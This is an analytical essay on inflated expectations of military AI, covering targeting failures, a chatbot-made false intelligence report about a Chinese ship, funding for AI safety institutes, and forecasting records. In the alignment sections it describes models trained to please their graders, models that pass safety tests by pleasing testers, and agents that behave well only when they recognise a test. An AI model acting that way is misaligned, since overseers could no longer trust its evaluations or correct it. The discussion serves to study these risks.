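In some calls from 2017 and 2018, the offices criticised deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several they told researchers not to use it. By about 2020, they were treating AI's spread as inevitable in the same kinds of call. Deep learning had improved greatly by then, but Widder and colleagues found little public evidence of success in military use to justify the change.

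They acknowledge that they chose documents to illustrate a pattern, without counting how often it occurs, and that they studied what the Pentagon asked for, not which proposals it funded. A stronger test would be to follow each admitted problem to see whether researchers solved it and, if not, whether funding stopped.

### From a demonstration to the field

Changing the conditions of a test can show whether a problem is really small. The Air Force changed them for the target-recognition program that proved far less accurate than its stated confidence implied. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin places this test within Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to find targets automatically in drone and satellite images.

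The original news report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, supports a slightly weaker account. It does not mention Maven and describes the system only as an experimental target-recognition program. Its source, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time," while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. He did not say how many images were involved.

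The program had first received data from a sensor pointed at a single missile from an oblique angle, and then from a different sensor pointed almost straight down at several missiles. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, nobody can tell from this account which change made the program perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and thought the Air Force should keep working on AI for finding targets.

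The false confidence was more dangerous than the low accuracy. An officer who believed the 90 percent figure would expect one wrong answer in ten but would get more than seven. If the program had reported 25 percent confidence, the officer would have known to ignore it.

Two other systems failed in similar ways. In a demonstration of software for the Ripsaw robotic tank, developers said it could distinguish armed from unarmed people, but it marked a tree the same way it marked a person walking nearby. Marines fooled another system, designed to detect people approaching a base, by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree or turning somersaults. The developers had trained it on how people normally move.

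Lin also describes military AI that works. The Air Force's PANDA system monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail, so that mechanics can replace them in advance. In a system called FORGE, AI helps process infrared satellite images, so operators can detect missile launches earlier and track fainter missiles for longer. AI in a fighter aircraft's radar warning receiver classifies radar threats faster and more accurately than older equipment.

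Unlike a targeting system, the maintenance system makes predictions that mechanics can check by inspecting the part, and no enemy is trying to deceive it. Missile warning is harder because an enemy may try to hide a launch and an error could be disastrous, so FORGE shows that AI can be useful even in a dangerous setting. However, Lin gives no error rates for these successes, which makes them difficult to compare with the failures.

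A faster system can also produce more work than people can check. In a 2025 U.S. Air Force experiment, software from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle problems in an hour. The Air Force reported that the software was about as accurate as human teams, although only 70 percent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid. It said a single adjustment would have raised that figure above 90 percent. If 70 percent of a batch of 6,000 were valid, 1,800 would be unsound, and even at 90 percent, 600 would be. Checking all 6,000 within the hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. Commanders would therefore need a reliable way to pick out a few good options, which thousands more options would not provide.

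### The war with Iran

The United States used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time in its 2026 war with Iran, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In late February an American missile struck an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators identified two main failures: staff missed an analyst's note about the school, and the military's information systems did not share data.

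Those findings do not show that an AI system mistook the school for a military target. People who want faster adoption can argue from them that better AI would have connected the systems and found the note, while people who want more caution can argue that selecting thousands of targets leaves staff less time to notice what is missing from a file. These arguments could both be true. Investigators could test the second by comparing how long staff spent reviewing each target in this war and in earlier ones.

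### The ship that was not carrying nuclear components

An incident during the same war provides clearer evidence of misplaced trust in AI. On 18 September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the military had circulated a false report that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

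Lillis and Cohen relied on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes long passages from their article. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that an analyst at special operations command had prepared it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

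One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. The US command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately comment. If the sources are right, a chatbot's error passed through several levels of the military before anyone caught it.

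Even an accurate tool can easily produce such an error when it is used to find something very rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components and a chatbot classifies 99 percent of cargoes correctly. Among 10,000 ships, it will probably flag the one real case but also about 100 innocent ships, so a flagged ship has only about a 1 percent chance of carrying the components. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise that chance, but the "99 percent accurate" figure would still give commanders far too much confidence.

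Officials also apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had been involved. Commanders who mistake a chatbot's guess for an experienced analyst's conclusion have no reason to check it. Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school which found that people who use AI language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". They studied people in general rather than intelligence analysts, who are professionally trained to doubt their sources. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that troops may be less inclined than their peers to trust AI tools. If so, the greater danger may be to readers further along the chain who do not know that a tool was used.

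### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also had trouble deciding which AI it can do without. Hegseth has been feuding publicly with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, over limits the company wanted to place on military uses of its technology. The Pentagon banned the company's products. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove them from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business, according to a New York Times report cited in *US AI arms race* (2026).

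Within a month the Air Force told the contractors they could ignore the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) adds that the NSA had been allowed to keep using Anthropic's products despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the company's Mythos model. The NSA was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

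Pentagon officials reply that the ban never cut them off from the most advanced AI. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, so Hegseth's 30-day limit is technically achievable. But four days leaves little time to test how a new model behaves in military work, and test results from the previous model may no longer apply.

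The reversal is evidence that officials underestimated how hard it would be to replace one company's products, or how useful they were. An official who expects AI companies to be interchangeable will see a supplier's restrictions as an unnecessary burden. Some restrictions may block legitimate uses, and elected governments have a good claim to decide for themselves which uses to allow. But a developer knows more than most of its customers about where its model fails, so the Pentagon should find out whether a particular restriction reflects the company's politics or its test results.

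### Buying too early or adopting too late

In *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations), Panter writes that a military that expects too much from AI may become overconfident, waste money and introduce new weaknesses into its forces, but that expecting too little may give a decisive advantage to an opponent that adapts faster.

As an example of the first error, Panter cites companies that have marketed language models as ready to immediately replace human analysts in combining sensitive intelligence. The chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship shows the risk of replacing people, since people caught the mistake.

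Panter's example of the second error is the alarm over studies in which language models often escalated simulated international crises, sometimes to nuclear war. Panter reports a counter-study in which simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced escalation. That is a fair reason not to treat the early results as a forecast of how a well-designed military system would behave. But if a few words can make a model much more cautious, a few different words might make it more aggressive, which is a reason to keep testing.

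The longer a military delays adopting AI, the more capability it forgoes. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, then by the time a model has spent three months in testing, the newest models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. This is a strong argument for moving quickly in office work, cyber defence and aircraft maintenance, where people can usually notice and reverse a mistake.

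The argument is weaker for weapons and intelligence that could start a fight, because nobody can reverse an attack. It is also weaker for large equipment purchases. The Pentagon can replace a disappointing chatbot in days, but it would be stuck for years with a fleet of drones whose software never worked as promised.

Buying AI too early can also lead to adopting it too late if setbacks make the military withdraw from it, as happened in the late 1980s. Ciocca and colleagues feared this outcome and attributed part of the danger to an unwillingness to tolerate failure. Their argument therefore supports early experiments as long as nobody promises too much.

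No such withdrawal has happened yet. The Pentagon has asked for more money, even after the strike on the school and the false report about the ship. Commercial demand for AI is also far larger than it was in the 1980s, so companies would probably keep improving their models even if the military stopped buying them. The armed forces would bear most of the loss, particularly if legislators angered by a failed targeting system also cut funding for maintenance and missile-warning software that works.

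## How inflated expectations affect attention to alignment risks

Military testers mostly look for systems that break down or give wrong answers. Alignment researchers also look for systems that competently pursue an aim nobody intended, which ordinary tests can miss. Their work takes money, skilled people and time with the newest models. Officials with inflated expectations of AI may decide that these resources are unnecessary or that they cannot spare them.

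Hype could crowd out alignment work in three ways. Officials who think they are in a race may see any delay as dangerous. They may equate AI security with protection from hackers, criminals and rival states. Or they may trust AI's reliability so much that they assume its developers have already solved alignment. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### When a race makes delay look dangerous

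Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is the clearest example, since he wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. President Trump takes a similar view of international rules, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes the White House as wary of any measure that could make American companies lose ground to Asian rivals.

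The race argument is weaker for alignment than for many other risks, because a country that loses control of an AI system may harm others as well as itself. Suppose two countries each build a powerful system with a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and either failure would harm both countries. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If one country's safety work cuts its own chance to 2 percent and the rival does nothing, the total falls to about 12 percent, which is nearly as large a drop as if the rival's system were completely safe.

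An official could reject alignment work by arguing that a rival such as China would gain a lead while the work was done, and would do more harm with that lead than the work would prevent. That argument depends on an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, so an official who exaggerates China's AI will also exaggerate the harm of taking time for alignment work.

A race does not always reduce attention to alignment risks. The Trump administration has made beating China in AI a national priority, yet in July 2025 the White House called for alignment funding similar to Britain's, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out. A government that wants to win has its own reasons to fund this research, because it has little use for a weapon that pursues the wrong aim.

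### What happened to the safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed concerns about what people might do with AI, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

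The change worried some critics of the AI industry. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced models. The institute considered such uses a security risk in themselves.

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and later events mostly support that claim. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment and control. In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most urgent and "under-resourced" challenges of the time.

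The project asks how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop those that do. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes these actions as risks to "our collective security". In Britain, then, "security" turned out to include misalignment.

The American change looks more like a retreat. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not mention alignment. It directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to compare American systems with rival ones, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the rival systems.

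Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie published a statement describing the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

A list of priorities is weak evidence of what staff do each day. The word "demonstrable" is also less restrictive than it sounds, because researchers can demonstrate misaligned behaviour in a laboratory before it harms anyone. Hype may not explain the change either, since Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations", and an official who disliked regulation could have made the same change with modest expectations of AI.

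### Whether alignment funding has fallen

Funding for alignment research in Britain has not shrunk. If enthusiasm for AI were crowding out this research, its funding should shrink as expectations rise, or at least grow more slowly than other spending on AI. The Alignment Project began with £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the money was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

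The growth may not have continued. The AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely that year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers justified the wider package by citing cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", so it is unclear how much will go to alignment.

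Alignment funding can also grow quickly and remain a tiny share of the total. The project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, while the Pentagon asked for nearly $54 billion for its uncrewed systems in 2027, about 1,500 times as much. The comparison is crude because much of the Pentagon's figure is not for AI and AI companies also fund alignment research. But it shows why alignment work could be crowded out even while its budget grows.

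Limited legal powers constrain the institute, as well as limited money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it cannot legally make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. OpenAI also supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, which gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests.

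### When reliability looks like alignment

Researchers have reasons to make AI sound more dependable than it is. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a "novelty trap" in which plentiful money and short deadlines reward people who exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down its safety and reliability problems. An official who hears these claims may conclude that developers have dealt with those problems.

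Good test results can then mislead the official about alignment, because a system that has learned to please its testers will also pass most tests. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has learned this. If such a model passes a safety test 98 percent of the time and a model with the right aims passes 99 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model just pleases its testers only from 30 percent to 29.8 percent. An official who takes the pass as proof of good aims will see little reason to fund research on telling the two kinds of model apart.

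There is little direct evidence of how often officials make this mistake. The commanders who nearly boarded a Chinese ship trusted a false report, but they misjudged the accuracy of a chatbot's answer, not the chatbot's aims. Researchers could test the idea by asking officials how reliable they think AI is and comparing the answers with what those officials spend on alignment.

At least one government has heard plainly that the alignment problem is unsolved. In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)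 reports.

### The case that AI companies have redefined safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an AI race has lowered the safety standards for military systems. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely a technology was to kill people, but society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people.

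Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race need not stop a country from setting strict limits. Khlaaf and West argue that no public body has set such limits for AI. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own loose standards, which they justify by citing the race with China and speculative catastrophes.

Khlaaf and West's best evidence concerns the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society first sets a limit on risk, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West find that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to set the limit. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the developers neither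 define the phrase nor quantify it.

Under the strictest industrial standard that Khlaaf and West describe, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times that people need it. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system met this standard. An official who reads "safety case" in an AI company's document may wrongly assume the company has done something comparable.

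This warning is fair, but the wider argument has weak points. Khlaaf and West put AI safety advocates and supporters of rapid military adoption largely in the same camp, although the two have often opposed each other. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance and Hegseth treated the language of alignment as an obstacle and did not borrow it to lower standards.

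Khlaaf and West also wrote in 2025 that military AI lacked definable success, but by 2026 the NSA was relying on a commercial model for cyber defence. Their doubts about reliability have held up much better than their doubts about capability.

They also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. But people fail too, as when staff missed the analyst's note about the Iranian school. A commander who must choose between people and software needs to know which would make fewer deadly mistakes.

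The most serious difficulty is their treatment of alignment. They regard alignment as part of the problem because they think it concerns a system's intent rather than the hazards the system creates in use. But an engineer listing the hazards of an AI agent would have to include the possibility that it pursues the wrong aim. Repeated trials may not reveal this hazard, since an agent that recognises a test could behave well in all 30,000 trials. Traditional safety engineers and alignment researchers therefore need each other's methods.

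Changes in terminology do not prove that anyone approved an unsafe system. Stronger evidence would be a military system that officials approved because of general capability tests but would have rejected after reviewing a traditional safety case.

### Whether extinction warnings are themselves hype

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe are the real hype. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. An essay in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on extinction. It suggests that highlighting a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with AI's present harms and costs.

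A developer can benefit from a warning that makes its product sound powerful, but the same warning makes costly regulation more likely. Several prominent signatories of such warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are known mainly as computer scientists, not as heads of AI companies.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined arguments about existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of academic literature in September 2024 and found 233 publications. After they removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about this risk, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

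Many of these papers compared machines with people or assumed that AI would become conscious. Many also moved from today's AI to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that matches people at most tasks, without defining it clearly. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such calculations make speculation look precise. They also found that almost no paper considered the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. They conclude that policymakers should treat these futures as "wishful worries" rather than priorities.

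The review is good evidence that a body of academic writing about extinction is poorly supported. It is much weaker evidence about alignment research, because Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which a paper reporting how a model behaved in an experiment may not contain. They acknowledge that their databases do not cover every publication or scientific view, and that publications without peer review dominate the debate.

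Some of their other arguments are weaker. They write that ties between Vance and technology investors helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. This claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's remark about hand-wringing. They also cite with approval a paper that expected slower hardware growth and declining research productivity to limit AI. In its letter, the AI Security Institute now reports evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, though it still calls the outcome "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

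### An experiment on distraction

Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, so people can't use the resources they devote to one possible future for other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in public opinion. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

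In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. All four groups then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

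The catastrophic headlines did change people's minds about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
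| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall fits the claim that catastrophe distracts people. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the striking results that so many tests will produce by chance. After the correction, the 0.18-point rise was the only clear result in the table, and the 0.42-point fall was borderline. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its rough 95 percent range, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely.

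People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another.

But the study can't show what happens inside governments. A citizen can worry about both bias and extinction, while a minister has to divide a budget and staff between them. When Kyle renamed the British institute, he excluded bias from its work and left bias to other programmes in his department. That is closer to the substitution critics fear, although he prioritised weapons and crime, not extinction. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while officials may hear the same warnings for years.

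### What experiments show about alignment in 2026

The criticism that extinction warnings are speculative does not apply to what researchers have found in existing models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the person or program that scores its answers during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

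Developers try to correct models' unwanted tendencies with further training, but this does not always work outside the situations they train for. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

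Neither finding depends on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive or how likely extinction is. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, a defence ministry would still need to know whether an agent in its logistics office was doing what the staff wanted or what would score well. Someone who thinks those forecasts are absurd can still repeat the experiment and check the result.

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run that lacked the safety training developers normally add, so their result cannot be used to estimate how often a released model prioritizes satisfying a grader. Lindsey covers only one company's models. Neither finding shows that misalignment will lead to catastrophe. Both findings come partly or wholly from developers, but they are more credible than praise from the same source would be because they reflect badly on the developers' products.

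### The dispute over pacing

The argument has moved from whether AI might become dangerous to whether governments should control how fast it improves. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

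In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The concern is reasonable. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 percent of a company's budget of $10 billion, but half of a budget of $40 million.

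Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, however, so many small developers might not be covered. Newer companies approaching the frontier would be most at risk. The waiting period would also restrict Anthropic by delaying its use of its own best model. Legislators could look at whom the final rules exempt and who would choose the evaluators, instead of guessing Amodei's motives. They would also need a sound estimate of China's AI capabilities, since the proposed wait is about as long as the measured lag of the best Chinese open-weight model.

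In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position between defending the status quo and expecting superintelligence to remake society. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

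They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI may not speed up alignment research as much as it has sped up mathematics, because it is hard to check whether a model has the right aims. They give priority to reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. This work would compete with alignment research for some of the same money, but it would limit the damage if alignment failed.

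### Why high expectations can help or hurt

The case for alignment research depends partly on two probabilities: that very capable AI will arrive soon, and that it will be misaligned if it does. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second, which gives a combined probability of 0.06. Someone who inflates only the first, to 0.6, will get 0.18 and overrate the danger threefold. Someone who is equally excited about AI's capabilities, but trusts developers so much that they also lower the second to 0.05, will get 0.03, half of what the evidence supports.

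High expectations helped create some of the institutions that now study alignment. *Big bang, low bar* reports that people were discussing AI's existential risks in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that same month. Some of those expectations may have exceeded the evidence at the time, but some of the money they attracted now funds experiments that can correct them.

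Something similar happened in November 2026, when the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. They said they believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham had already promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI. A day after receiving the letter, he quoted it to a parliamentary committee and set out principles for the agreement. The core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans always retain control over AI systems.

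American leaders also expect very powerful AI but have drawn a different conclusion. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the former US AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

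## How well forecasts of military technology and AI have matched events

The British and American governments are preparing for AI far more powerful than today's. Nobody can yet check whether they are right to expect it, but some older forecasts have held up better than SDI's failed promises would suggest.

### What writers in the 1990s expected of 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gathered 81 predictions about military technology made in the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. Their sources were a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how fully the predictions had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), with at least four scientists rating each one. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave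 extra weight to those who knew the field best.

The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a 2002 study by Albright that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trend toward cheaper and more powerful computers, which was already under way in 1967 and which forecasters could extend.

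### How scoring can flatter a forecast

The judges counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built a system that passed its tests, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this standard, since whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics as well as engineering. But a weapon could meet the standard without being affordable or useful in battle. A weapon gives a military advantage only if it works in the field and no countermeasure cancels it, and the judges did not test either condition.

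The deadline was generous too, because a technology could arrive at any time up to 2020. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti also cite, Fye and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval. Only 14 percent of forecasts made eleven or more years ahead passed. If someone predicted in 1996 that a technology would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the earliest date they would accept is 2013. The difference matters to an official preparing a defence against the technology.

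Kott and Perconti excluded predictions that were too vague to judge, which probably removed some of the weakest forecasts. They also rewrote statements that a technology was possible as statements that it would exist. This gives a cautious forecaster full credit for a success and full blame for a failure, so it may not have raised the score. But it hides whether forecasters were more confident about the predictions that came true.

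Some of the predictions were very safe, such as the wide use of computers by armies on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. The novel put an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, while the scholar predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one. The sources disagreed similarly about laser weapons, so an official who had read them all in 2000 would still have had to decide which to believe.

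Kott and Perconti's even more favourable figure is that 89 percent of the predictions pointed to research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. This test is too easy, because a funder can make a forecast "correct" by continuing to pay for the research. The rail gun would probably have passed in 2018, three years before the US Navy cancelled it.

Kott and Perconti's most important omission is technologies that nobody predicted. They acknowledge that they did not look for these, and that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. They show that writers in the 1990s described many systems that later existed, but not how often an army relying on those writers would have been surprised.

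### Four Russian weapons in Ukraine

Once a weapon is used in war, analysts can judge whether it matters as well as whether it exists. Tracy compared what officials and analysts expected of four long-range Russian weapons with what happened when Russia first used them against Ukraine.

| Weapon | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Too fast for any defence | Ukraine reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it |
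| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile | Very little before its first use, then alarm | Its first strike, in November 2024, reportedly did limited damage |
| UMPK, a kit that turns old bombs into glide bombs | A sign of Russian desperation | It helped Russian troops advance, and Ukraine had little success in stopping it |

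"Hypersonic" literally means faster than five times the speed of sound, but ordinary ballistic missiles also reach that speed. Hypersonic weapons, unlike ballistic missiles, use lift from the air to stay up for much of their flight, which lets them manoeuvre. The Kinzhal is a doubtful case by this definition because it is an older ground-launched missile adapted for aircraft, but many commentators accepted President Putin's description of it as hypersonic.

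General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said "There is no defense against hypersonic" weapons. Russia first fired Kinzhals at Ukraine in March 2022. In May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor that dated from the late 1990s. Milley was therefore wrong that no defence existed, although a defence that fails in three attempts out of four is still weak.

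The glide bomb had attracted little attention because Germany had used similar weapons in the Second World War. Russia fitted its existing bombs with kits that added wings and satellite guidance, so aircraft could release them about 70 kilometres from the target. The bombs give off little heat because they have no engine, and their small size makes them hard to see on radar. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025.

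Four weapons in one war are a small sample. Tracy also excluded small drones because they carry much less explosive material, which left out another large surprise. In *Beyond the Hype*, a Texas National Security Review interview, Tracy says most analysts had been thinking about large, sophisticated drones, but the war brought widespread use of small, cheap ones.

### When use comes too late to correct a forecast

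Tracy calls the change in opinion "normalization through use". Once people have seen a weapon in battle, they stop describing it as revolutionary or obsolete and treat it as an ordinary weapon with modest effects. But "ordinary" is a broad category if it includes both a missile that changed little and a bomb that helped an army advance. To test Tracy's theory properly, researchers would have to decide beforehand which results would count as extraordinary.

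Tracy names nuclear weapons as an exception, and they show why officials can't always wait for a technology's use to correct their expectations. Because the Kinzhals carried conventional explosives, Ukraine could learn from the ones it failed to stop. If a defence has a one in four chance of stopping each missile, its chance of stopping all of four nuclear-armed missiles is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent. An AI system that could start a war or escape human control poses the same problem, since the first failure might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

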